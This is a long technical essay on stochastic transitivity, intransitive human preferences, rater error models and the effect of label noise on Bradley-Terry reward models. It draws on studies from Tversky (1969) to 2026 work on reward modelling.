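Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Bradley-Terry then implies strong transitivity, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and neither gap is negative. Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, because if the share choosing A over C is at least the larger of the other two shares, it is also at least the smaller. Moderate transitivity implies weak transitivity, because the smaller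 share is itself at least one half.

Moderate transitivity also implies the triangle inequality. If P(A over C) is at least the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C), subtracting it from their sum leaves at most the larger of the two, which can't exceed 1. Reordering the options adds only the requirement that P(A over B) + P(B over C) be at least P(A over C), which holds because both shares on the left are at least one half.

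The converse of each implication is false. Shares of 90%, 90% and 95% are strongly transitive but do not fit Bradley-Terry, which would require the third share to be 98.8%. Shares of 80%, 60% and 70% are moderately but not strongly transitive. The two advisers show that weak transitivity and the triangle inequality don't imply each other, since each adviser satisfies one condition and violates the other. The two conditions together don't imply moderate transitivity either, because shares of 70%, 70% and 60% satisfy both but are not moderately transitive.

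Regenwetter and colleagues measured how much each condition rules out. With three options and the three shares picked at random, weak transitivity holds 75% of the time, the triangle inequality 67% of the time, and both together 62.5% of the time. With five options and ten shares, the figures fall to 12%, 5% and about 3%. Comparing five responses is therefore a fairly demanding test of these conditions, while comparing only three tests them very little.

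With six or more options, every mixture of strict rankings still satisfies the triangle inequalities, but choice frequencies can satisfy them without coming from any such mixture. He and Natenzon give an example with six options. Option 1 always beats 3 and 6, option 2 always beats 3 and 5, and option 4 always beats 5 and 6. A ranking with 3 above 4 must have 2 above 6 and 1 above 5, and a ranking with 6 above 2 must have 1 above 5. So no ranking can contain more than one of "3 above 4", "6 above 2" and "5 above 1", and in any mixture their shares add up to at most 100%. Yet a moderately transitive set of choice frequencies can have shares of 52%, 44% and 44%, which add up to 140%, so no mixture can produce it. A complete description of what mixtures can produce takes 910 constraints for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes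 and flow polytopes* (2022) notes that a manageable characterisation for any number of options is apparently out of reach.

Any choice shares that fit moderate utility satisfy the triangle inequalities, so with five options or fewer, some mixture of strict rankings fits them equally well. For example, a hundred children with strict rankings could produce the same shares as Savage's hesitant child. Suppose 50 rank the bicycle with the bell first, the plain bicycle second and the pony last, 48 rank the pony first and the plain bicycle last, and 2 rank the bicycle with the bell first and the plain bicycle last. The bicycle with the bell is then chosen over the plain one 100% of the time and over the pony 52% of the time, while the plain bicycle is chosen over the pony 50% of the time. So we can't tell from choice shares whether the bicycle and the pony are hard to compare or different children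 want different things. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) warns of this problem in pooled data generally, and finds that differences between people could account for apparent comparison difficulty in two existing experiments, one of them on snack foods.

### Cycles in frequencies and cycles in preferences

Jim mistook a cycle in his adviser's choice shares for a cycle in what she wanted. If she had one fixed ranking and made errors less than half the time on each pair, she would choose the place she ranked higher most of the time in every pair, and weak transitivity would hold. A real violation of weak transitivity therefore rules out a single ranking with errors that infrequent. Likewise, a real violation of the triangle inequality shows that error-free choices from changing strict rankings can't fully explain what she chose.

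Shares that break both conditions can come from people without cyclical preferences, as an example from Si shows. Shares of 65% for A-B, 65% for B-C and 10% for A-C could come from two people in equal numbers. One ranks the options C, A, B and has shares of 90%, 40% and 10% for the same pairs. The other ranks them B, C, A and has shares of 40%, 90% and 10%. Each person's shares satisfy weak transitivity, and each person finds one pair hard to compare. Pooling people who rank the options differently and waver on difficult pairs is enough to break both conditions.

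Birnbaum and Gutierrez warn that pooled shares can satisfy both weak transitivity and the triangle inequality even when many people systematically violate transitivity. As an extreme case, suppose half the raters always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other half always make the opposite choices. Every rater has cyclical preferences, but every pooled share is 50%, so the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly with three equal scores. Birnbaum and Gutierrez therefore recommend looking at the full pattern of each person's choices, which is lost in pooling.

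Chance can also produce cycles. A rater who is indifferent between three responses and picks at random has a true share of 50% on every pair. If each pair is compared an odd number of times, one response in the pair must win a majority. There are eight equally likely combinations of winners, and two of them are cycles, so the observed majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. Collecting more comparisons brings the observed shares closer to 50% but doesn't make cycles less frequent.

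A test that finds no significant violation doesn't establish that a condition holds, because there may be too little data. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test by assuming that weak transitivity fails and asking whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The paper lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the fields that rely on pairwise comparisons. The test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, and the paper's simulations use between 100 and 900 per pair. Nearly all reward-model training data are sparse, meaning that raters never compare some of the pairs, and Toyoda leaves that case to future work.

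## The dispute over intransitive choices, from Tversky to response times

By the late 1960s, at least seven experiments had looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity in people's preferences, and none had found a significant one. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce violations on purpose. He asked whether the right options could reliably lead some people to choose in a cycle, rather than whether people's preferences are generally transitive. Psychologists and economists have argued about his results ever since, largely because they disagree about why one person's choices vary. The dispute matters for reward models because their scores can't represent a cycle.

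### How a sensible rule can produce a cycle

Suppose an employer cares far more about intelligence than about experience, but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer hires the one with the higher score. Otherwise the employer hires the more experienced one. In this example, adapted from Tversky, there are three applicants:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
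|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X and Y are only 3 points apart, so the employer prefers X, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer prefers Y to Z. But X and Z are 6 points apart, so the employer prefers Z to X. These preferences form a cycle, although the employer has made no mistake and has not changed their mind. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. It's lexicographic because one attribute takes priority, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary, and a semiorder because small differences on that attribute don't count. A rater who chooses the more accurate response, but goes by tone when the difference in accuracy is small, could form the same kind of cycle with three responses.

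Tversky's other mechanism, the additive difference model, ignores nothing. A person compares two options one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages and disadvantages. With two attributes, the person prefers x to y, or is indifferent, when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) ≥ 0

where u₁(x) is the value of x on attribute 1, and φ₁ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. If each φ just multiplies the difference by a constant, the rule amounts to comparing total scores, and preferences are transitive. Cycles can appear when large differences count disproportionately on one attribute but not on the other.

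For example, suppose a person compares five gambles, a to e, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. To this person, a prize difference of k steps counts for 2.5k, and a probability difference of k steps counts for k². For gambles two steps apart, the prize difference outweighs the probability difference by 5 to 4, so the person prefers a to c and c to e. For gambles four steps apart, the probability difference outweighs the prize difference by 16 to 10, so the person prefers e to a.

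### Tversky's experiment

The experiment used five gambles of this kind:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so people could easily see a 25-cent difference in the prize but not a 1/24 difference in the chance of winning. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize when two gambles were neighbours in the list, and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

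In a pretest, eighteen Harvard students compared each pair of neighbours, and a with e, three times. Eight mostly chose the bigger prize on at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, but mostly chose e over a. Only those eight went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions they compared all ten pairs 20 times each, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

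Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight participants had majority choices that broke weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky reported a significant violation for five of them. One participant explained that he took the higher prize when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were not. He said "I do not think so, but I am not sure" when asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices.

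The pretest was a reasonable way to find out whether such people exist, but because of it, the result of five out of eight can't show how common they are. The cycles also depended on the exact gambles. When Tversky gave the pretest to 36 other students, 13 met the criterion with these gambles. Only 6 did when he doubled the differences in probability, and 8 when he made the differences between prizes smaller. Someone picking at random would meet the criterion about 16% of the time, or five or six of the 36, so the number who met it was clearly above chance only for the original gambles.

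### A corrected test and a different condition

Tversky compared each person's result with a standard chi-square distribution. In *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985), Iverson and Falmagne showed this was the wrong distribution. The standard theory assumes the best-fitting values could move a little in any direction and still be allowed. But weak stochastic transitivity limits the choice shares, and when the observed shares fall outside those limits, the best-fitting permitted shares lie at a limit, such as 50%. With the correct distribution, only one of the violations was significant. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues consider that analysis conservative and report that more accurate methods, developed since, find three significant violations.

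Few people noticed Iverson and Falmagne's correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of the original experiment in 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. They also rejected weak stochastic transitivity as a test of whether preferences are transitive, because someone can violate it without ever having a cyclical preference, as Jim's adviser does. They tested the triangle inequality instead.

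On this test, six of the eight original participants broke at least one of the 20 triangle inequalities that apply to five options, but only one did so clearly (p = 0.01) and another was borderline (p = 0.05). Participant 1's results show how much the choice of condition matters. This person chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, slightly over the limit of 1. None of the participant's six violations was much larger, and chance alone could produce a misfit as large as this participant's about a third of the time.

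Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 students, whom they did not screen. Each student compared every pair of gambles 20 times in each of three sets of five. The first set updated the original prizes to 2007 dollars. In the second, every gamble had an expected value of $8.80, which should make choosing harder. In the third, the prizes were gift certificates for things like sandwiches and film rentals. The triangle inequality failed significantly in only 2 of the 54 data sets, three per student. The paper reports 23 data sets as perfect fits, meaning the observed shares satisfied every inequality, although its person-by-person results show 36.

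In 54 tests at the 5% level, chance alone could produce two or three significant results, and there were two. But both came from the same person, each with p below 0.01, and false positives should be scattered among the participants, so that person may be a real exception.

A test that finds so few violations might be weak. To check, Regenwetter and colleagues picked 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from those that violate the condition, and simulated an experiment with 20 choices per pair for each set. The test detected 76.6% of the violations. That is good power on average, but the average covers every kind of violation, and most look nothing like the pattern in the original experiment. The test can also miss a true cycle. Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but a third of their choices are errors. They then choose A over B 2/3 of the time, B over C 2/3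 of the time, and A over C 1/3 of the time. These shares are the same as those of Jim's adviser, and they satisfy the triangle inequality.

### Birnbaum's reply: look at patterns, and allow for errors

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that weak stochastic transitivity is a poor test, but argued that the triangle inequality has the same flaw, because both conditions use only choice shares. For example, suppose two people, Ann and Ben, each compare A, B and C in 100 rounds. Ann ranks them A, B, C in 33 rounds, C, A, B in 33 and B, C, A in 34. Ben prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 rounds, and has the opposite cycle in the other 34. Ann chooses A over B in 66% of rounds, B over C in 67% and A over C in 33%, while Ben's shares are 66%, 66% and 34%. Both satisfy the triangle inequality, although Ann is transitive in every round and Ben in none.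 A researcher can tell them apart only by looking at which choices each person made in the same round.

The test also assumes that a person draws a ranking for each choice independently of earlier ones. Birnbaum checked this in the data from the 18 students. If the draws were independent, rounds close together would be no more alike than rounds far apart. But for 15 of the 18 students, agreement between rounds fell as the distance between them grew, with a median correlation of −0.58. People's preferences, or their way of choosing, seem to drift during an experiment.

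Independence fails even more clearly when researchers pool different people, because people have different tastes and tend to keep them. In one of Birnbaum's earlier experiments, 327 people made the same choice between two gambles twice. If the two answers had been independent, about 146 people would have switched, but only 71 did. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 pooled data sets and found significant violations of the triangle inequality in only four. The lack of independence undermines this result, and they gave it little weight themselves, partly because they too doubted that the choices were independent.

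Birnbaum also objected that the mixture model allows no errors, although people sometimes pick a gamble that is plainly worse in every respect. In his true-and-error model, a person has one set of true preferences, transitive or not, during a block of trials, and each pair of gambles has its own error rate. He estimates those rates from how often people reverse their choice when a pair comes up again in the same block.

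Despite these objections, Birnbaum largely agreed with the conclusion. In his own experiment with similar gambles, he had estimated that only about 1% of people were truly intransitive on a set of three. In the 18-student data, most people seemed to have one transitive ranking and to make occasional errors. But he suspected that a few of the original violations were real, and pointed to student number 4. This student chose the higher prize 80%, 85% and 90% of the time on three neighbouring pairs in a chain of four gambles, but only 20% of the time when choosing between the first and last. The cycle appeared in 12 of 20 rounds. If the student had drawn a transitive ranking independently for each choice, the cycle would appear at most 31.6% of the time, so 12 or more would be very unlikely (p = 0.008). The result is weaker than it looks, however, because a cycle could have turned up in any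 of five such sets of four gambles.

He had stronger evidence against the lexicographic semiorder as the cause. About 95% of people preferred a gamble with a 5% chance of $4.25, and otherwise $3.25, to one with a 5% chance of $7.25, and otherwise $1.25. When both chances rose from 5% to 95%, only 7% preferred the first gamble. Someone using a lexicographic semiorder would make the same choice each time, ignoring the probability because it's the same in both gambles. In four more studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combine attributes instead of choosing by one alone. So even if the cycles are real, this rule probably does not explain most of them.

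### The same choices, different verdicts

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) reanalyzed the original data using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models, averaged over all the choice probabilities each model allows. A significance test checks only whether some permitted set of probabilities could plausibly have produced the data. Participants whose shares lie just outside the limits can therefore pass a significance test but still count against the condition on a Bayes factor, because most of the permitted probabilities predict their choices badly. The table shows how many of the eight participants count as evidence against the condition in the earlier analyses and in this one, whose results are reported by Ranyard and colleagues.

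| Analysis | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, standard chi-square test | 5 | not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne, corrected test | 1 | not tested |
| More recent significance tests | 3 | 1, with another borderline |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, Bayes factors | 6 | 3 |

Every row uses the same 1,600 choices. The number of apparently intransitive people ranges from one to six because the analyses differ in which condition a transitive person must meet and how much evidence is needed to reject it.

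### Choices that look transitive without transitive preferences

A low rate of cycles in people's choices doesn't prove that they have stable, transitive preferences and make occasional mistakes. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show this in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* by considering a person who has no settled preferences between gambles. To compare two gambles, the person imagines one possible outcome of each and picks the gamble with the better one, then imagines new outcomes for the next comparison. With three gambles, the choices form a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. If the person instead draws a new ranking of the gambles for each choice, the maximum is one third. The argument depends on there being few options, because with many similar gambles, a person who samples outcomes is almost certain to produce a cycle somewhere.

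These limits also help show when cycles are too common to be random. Butler and Pogrebna (2018) asked 100 people to choose between gambles with three equally likely prizes. In one set, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. A person who wants the gamble most likely to win would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A person who imagines one outcome of each gamble, afresh for each choice, and picks the higher would choose in that cycle about 25% of the time and in the opposite cycle about 5% of the time.

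Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found a very different result. In the first round, 59 of the 100 people showed the opposite cycle, and 26 of them did so again in the second round. Nobody showed the expected cycle both times. Independent draws from changing rankings could not easily explain this either, because they would produce any particular cycle at most 8/27 of the time. The true-and-error model estimates that 51% of people truly have the opposite cycle, but it fits this set of gambles poorly, so the exact figure is doubtful. Three of the eleven sets gave convincing evidence of true cycles, and the average estimate for the opposite cycle over all eleven was 18%. The cycles ran in the direction predicted by regret theory, in which people give extra weight to missing out on a much larger prize, such as the 27.

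### What response times add

A person who chooses x over y 60% of the time may still prefer y on average. Suppose they feel a pull of strength 1 towards x on 60% of occasions and a pull of strength 2 towards y on the other 40%. Their average pull towards x is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so on average they prefer y. If noise can be lopsided in this way, someone whose average preferences are transitive may still violate weak stochastic transitivity.

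*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses response times to get around this problem. People usually decide faster when they feel strongly. In the example, the choices of y would be fewer but quicker, which would show that the 60% share is misleading.

In their model, the pull towards x on a given occasion is V = v(x, y) + ε. Here v(x, y) is the underlying strength of preference, which is positive if the person prefers x, and ε is noise with an average of zero. The noise can have almost any shape and can differ from pair to pair. The person chooses x when V is positive, and chooses faster the further V is from zero. Now suppose that, for every time limit t,

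P(choosing x within time t) ≥ P(choosing y within time t)

Choosing within a time limit means that V is further from zero than some amount s. The condition therefore says that P(V > s) is at least P(V < −s) for every s. The average of V is

v(x, y) = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds

The bracket is never negative, so v(x, y) can't be negative either. We can conclude from the choices and their timing that the person does not prefer y to x, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. If the inequality is strict for some time limit, the person must prefer x.

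A revealed transitivity violation occurs when the preferences this method finds form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Fluctuating tastes can't produce one within the model. If a person has transitive utilities on each occasion, each option also has an average utility, and preferences based on those averages can't form a cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles much like the originals. In the one by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people made each choice 12 times under each of four conditions. In the one by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people made each choice 20 times in a brain scanner, with four seconds per choice. The percentages below are averages over people.

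| Result | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for which the method reveals a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Loops in which it does so for every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that are nontransitive | 19% | 14% |
| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity that the method confirms | 19% | 40% |

The figures of 19% and 14% are thus percentages of the loops for which every preference is known, not of people or choices. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 40% in one experiment and from 0% to 50% in the other. For most violations of weak stochastic transitivity, the method could not establish whether the cause was noise or a true cycle.

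In the most common cycles, people accepted small trade-offs one at a time but rejected them combined. In one cycle, they twice gave up $1.27 for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, but then preferred the original option, which offered $2.54 more with a chance 2/24 lower. These cycles run in the opposite direction to those in the 1969 experiment, though the other data set also contained cycles in the 1969 direction.

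Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model built from transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. That seems too strong. The proof is about true probabilities, but they estimated them from 12 or 20 choices per pair, so an indifferent person could appear to have a cycle by luck. The conclusion also depends on speed reflecting strength of preference. Suppose Jim's adviser takes exactly two seconds to answer every question, because she only has to remember what day it is. Within any time limit, she picks the alumni centre over the library at least as often as the reverse, and the same holds for the other two majority choices. Using their method, we would wrongly conclude that she has a true cycle, even though her ranking is transitive every day. The method rules out a very wide range of explanations based on noise, but only among people who choose faster when their preference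 is stronger.

### How many people have real cycles

Ranyard and colleagues compared the two mechanisms from 1969 using the original data and four later experiments with similar gambles. They simplified the additive difference model to two parameters, so that the log-odds of choosing the gamble with the bigger prize are a₀ + a₁k when the gambles are k steps apart in the list. In the rival model, which includes the lexicographic semiorder, the log-odds jump at some threshold instead of changing linearly with k.

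For participant 1 in the original experiment, the straight line gives probabilities of 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% for choosing the larger prize when the gambles are one, two, three and four steps apart. The majority choice switches to the gamble with the better chance of winning between two and three steps, so weak stochastic transitivity fails. But the largest sum in the triangle inequality is 0.64 + 0.64 − 0.20 = 1.08, only slightly above the limit of 1. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.18, so a test of this inequality alone would rarely detect the violation. This helps explain how one side could see a clear cycle while the other saw no significant evidence of one.

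Ranyard and colleagues found that one of the two models, in a form that violates weak stochastic transitivity, fitted well and better than the alternatives for two-thirds of the participants for whom predictions could be made. Those participants were only part of the sample. In the original experiment, for instance, the pretest predicted intransitive choices for only 8 of the 18 people. Among all participants, the additive difference model, in a form that violates one of the two conditions, did significantly better than the threshold model for about 20%. This again suggests that people who choose in cycles often weigh all the differences instead of ignoring small ones.

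Estimates vary even for a single data set. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention two earlier analyses of the 30 people in the brain-scanner experiment. In one, models allowing intransitivity fit 7 of them best. In the other, an additive difference model with violations of weak stochastic transitivity fit 14 well. A good fit is an easier standard than the best fit, so the two results are compatible, but neither gives a firm count.

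Both sides can now accept that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences don't, and that satisfying the triangle inequality doesn't rule out cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data. Most of the choices in these experiments are compatible with transitive preferences, but a minority of people probably have cyclic ones, especially when each option is slightly better than the last on one attribute and slightly worse on another. Finding these cycles requires repeated choices by the same person, which preference datasets seldom contain.

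## Errors: when a choice misreports a preference

Repeated choices can also show how often people make choice errors, picking the option they like less. The harm these errors do to a reward model depends on which pairs of options they occur in.

### Slips, close calls and hard comparisons

Errors can follow several patterns, which produce different choice shares.

- Slips happen at the same rate on every pair. A rater who loses track of which response is on the left may pick the wrong one 10% of the time, however much better the other one is.
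- Errors from closeness become rarer as the gap in value grows. A rater may easily confuse two nearly equal answers, but will hardly ever confuse a good one with a terrible one.
- Errors from comparison difficulty can differ between two pairs with the same gap in value. It's easier to choose between two recipes that differ in one quantity than between a recipe and a video script.

The table gives the chance of a wrong choice under each pattern. The last column is for a pair that is hard to compare, and uses the same formula as the closeness column but with a noise scale of 4 instead of 1.

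| Gap in value | Slips at 10% | Closeness | Hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 38% | 47% |
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 44% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 38% |
| 4 | 10% | 2% | 27% |

Bradley-Terry describes only errors that occur because two responses are close in reward. If all the variability in the labels is error, the chance of a wrong choice is σ(−gap), where the gap is the difference in reward, and nothing else about the rater or the pair can change it. When raters mislabel an obvious pair by mistake, the model can fit the wrong labels only by shrinking the gap. It also shrinks the gap when a pair is hard to compare.

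### Asking the same question twice

The true-and-error model, which Birnbaum used in the dispute over intransitive choices, estimates error rates from repeated choices. Suppose a fraction p of people truly prefer A to B, and everyone else prefers B. Each person misreports their preference with probability e, independently each time. Someone can choose A and then B in two ways. Either they prefer A and made an error the second time, or they prefer B and made an error the first time. The probability is

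p(1 − e)e + (1 − p)e(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

Choosing B and then A has the same probability, so the chance of two different answers is 2e(1 − e). Because p cancels out, a researcher can estimate the error rate without knowing what people prefer. If d is the fraction of repeats on which the two answers differ, then

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

The researcher can then correct the pool's choice share for errors:

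p = (choice share of A − e) / (1 − 2e)

In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) applied the model to students' choices between gambles. The students changed their answer on about 13% of repeated choices, which gives an average error rate of 0.07. Some students were consistently less reliable than others.

The error rates also varied between pairs, in a way that Bradley-Terry can't explain. One pair offered $37 for sure or a 50% chance of $100, and the students split almost evenly. When the pair came up again, only 9 of 127 students changed their answer, which gives an error rate of 4%. The rate would be close to 50% if error explained the whole split, so the split came mostly from students who wanted different things and chose consistently. On two other pairs, about two thirds of the students agreed, but 24 and 25 changed their answers, which gives an error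 rate of 11% for each pair.

The model can go wrong when people don't hold the fixed preferences it assumes. The table applies the model to the four worlds of the bread example. In each world, 70% of choices go to response A, which is curt but correct.

| World | Answers that change on the repeat | Estimated e | Estimated share who prefer A | What raters really prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, choice error | 42% | 0.30 | 100% | everyone prefers A |
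| 2, indifference | 30% | 0.18 | 82% | 40% prefer A, nobody prefers B |
| 3, context | 42% | 0.30 | 100% | it varies with the occasion |
| 4, heterogeneity | 0% | 0 | 70% | 70% prefer A, 30% prefer B |

The estimates are right in worlds 1 and 4. In world 3 the model counts every change of context as an error, and in world 2 it estimates that 18 raters prefer B when none do.

A retest also misses errors that people repeat. A rater who doesn't know that the warm response gets a detail wrong may choose it both times, so a retest measures carelessness better than ignorance. The estimated error rates can also be imprecise. In Birnbaum's 2020 reanalysis of choices by 100 people, one estimate was 20%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 50%, the whole range the model allows.

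Errors can make a stable preference look unstable if one way of asking is noisier than another. Suppose someone prefers a safe gamble to a risky one, but errs 5% of the time when choosing between them and 35% of the time when putting a price on each. They will favour the safe gamble 95% of the time when choosing and 65% of the time when pricing. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that a stable preference requires only that both figures fall on the same side of 50%.

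In 70 to 80% of 747 experiments that compared choices with valuations, people seemed to favour the safer option more when choosing. Yet 80 to 90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences plus noise. Where the same people had given both choices and valuations, a stricter test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets, although that test assumes the noise is normally distributed. Pooled results may therefore be compatible with noise alone only because they are too coarse to rule it out.

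### A retest with chatbot answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reported a small retest with chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Implied e |
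|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.15 |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.20 |

An e of 0.20 would mean that one label in five misreports what the rater prefers, but this estimate comes from a small sample. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the overall agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which puts e between about 0.13 and 0.32. The difference between "much better" and "slightly better" could also be due to chance.

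The answer scale is another reason for caution, because participants could answer "about the same". A move from a preference to a tie counted as disagreement, but the true-and-error model has no ties. If half of the 24 disagreements were moves to a tie, only 12 of the remaining 63 comparisons were reversals, and e would be about 0.11. People may also have changed their minds in three days.

Khorasani and colleagues found stronger evidence that stated strength predicts reliability, using agreement between different raters in the public dataset HelpSteer3. They set aside one rater's judgement and looked at pairs on which all the others agreed. The rater they had set aside agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the others' preferences were weak on average, and 100% of the time when they were strong. These rates are high partly because the test leaves out pairs on which the other raters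 disagreed. The pattern fits the idea that raters make more errors when the options are close, but it would also appear if raters gave weaker answers on pairs that were hard to compare.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its reward model's 72.8% accuracy on clear preferences as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement, as though that agreement were a ceiling. Under the true-and-error model, the ceiling is higher. Two labels from the same person can disagree because either one is wrong, while a perfect prediction of the true preference disagrees with a label only when that label is wrong. If the error rate e is 0.15, a perfect reward model would match about 85% of the labels.

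### What errors do to the reward gap

Suppose that a random 10% of labels point the wrong way. The choice share of A becomes

new share = 0.9 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share)

| True share | Share with errors | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

The errors keep the pairs in the same order, but they shrink large gaps the most. Since no share can exceed 90%, no gap can exceed 2.20. As with the pasta and tax prompts, no single value of the penalty τ can correct both large and small gaps.

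Uniform errors also make choices inconsistent with Bradley-Terry, which assumes that the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Suppose that, without errors, A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, so the true gap between A and C is 5.89. If 10% of choices are reversed at random, A beats B 86% of the time, B beats C 86% of the time, and A beats C 89.8% of the time. The first two rates imply a gap of 3.63 between A and C, while the third implies 2.17. A model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons estimates the gap as 2.90, about half its true size, but still ranks the responses correctly.

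Errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula do less harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from those error-free raters would have given. These errors fell mainly on close pairs, as expected under the model. The results still followed the same scaling trend as with error-free labels, though the theory predicts this only with more comparisons.

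If the error rate depends on the pair in some other way, the model can rank responses in the wrong order, as it did when it placed a long, technical response below a worse one because raters found the two hard to compare. Collecting more labels of the same kind would reinforce that error.

### Training on deliberately wrong labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how wrong labels affect real reward models. The paper also reports an experiment in which people rarely noticed that a page had swapped their choices. The reward model data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of these comparisons and trained two kinds of reward model on the results, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). The test set of 8,552 comparisons kept its original labels.

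Accuracy fell slowly at first, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It dropped to chance, a fall of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The average reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

Most of this follows from arithmetic, since uniform errors shrink gaps but preserve their order. A reward model that matched the choice shares exactly would lose half of any gap by the time the swap rate reached 25%, and sooner if the gap was large. Gemma's figure of 32.6% is above that limit, but it depends on the curve fitted to the results, because Wu tested nothing between 30% and 50%. Wu suggests that larger models may withstand errors better, but two models are too few to show this.

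Individual rankings changed more than the small changes in accuracy suggest. With 30% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed the order of 20.4% of the test pairs compared with the model trained on the original labels. Some reversals introduced errors and others corrected them, so they largely cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Retraining on identical labels with a different random seed would probably reverse some pairs as well.

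Errors on hard pairs did more harm than errors on easy pairs. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps (the easy pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (the hard pairs). Swapping the easy pairs reversed 23% of DeBERTa's test rankings, while swapping the hard pairs reversed 40%, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random. This test is harsher than real life because an unsure rater picks the wrong response up to half the time, whereas Wu made every label on the hard pairs wrong.

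Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were swapped, the benefit over a random pick, as measured by the model trained on the original labels, fell from 0.335 to about zero. This was inevitable because the swapped labels contained no information about quality. But every corrupted model gave its own picks increasingly high scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement.

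Even the original labels contain errors. Wu estimates an error rate of 10 to 15%, based on Anthropic's researchers agreeing with the raters only about 63% of the time. This estimate looks low, because if researchers and raters had the same preferences and made errors equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%. Wu's estimate makes sense only if much of their disagreement was about what makes a good response.

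### Noise scales that differ between raters and prompts

Choice shares for a single pair aren't enough to determine the noise scale, so methods that let the scale differ between raters or prompts need more information or assumptions.

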